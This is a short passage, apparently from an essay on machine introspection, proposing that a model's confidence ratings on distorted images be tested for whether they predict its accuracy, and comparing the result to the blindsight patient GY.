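Researchers could still test whether a model's ratings reflect anything about its own processing. They could show it blank images and images distorted to many different degrees, and see whether its ratings predict which of its answers are right. To rule out that the model was repeating what people say about blurred pictures, they could distort the images in ways no one is likely to have described. If the ratings still predicted its accuracy, the model would have some usable information about how well it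 was doing. This would not settle whether the model was conscious, because GY also had a little such information about his blind field, and researchers still disagree about what he experienced.
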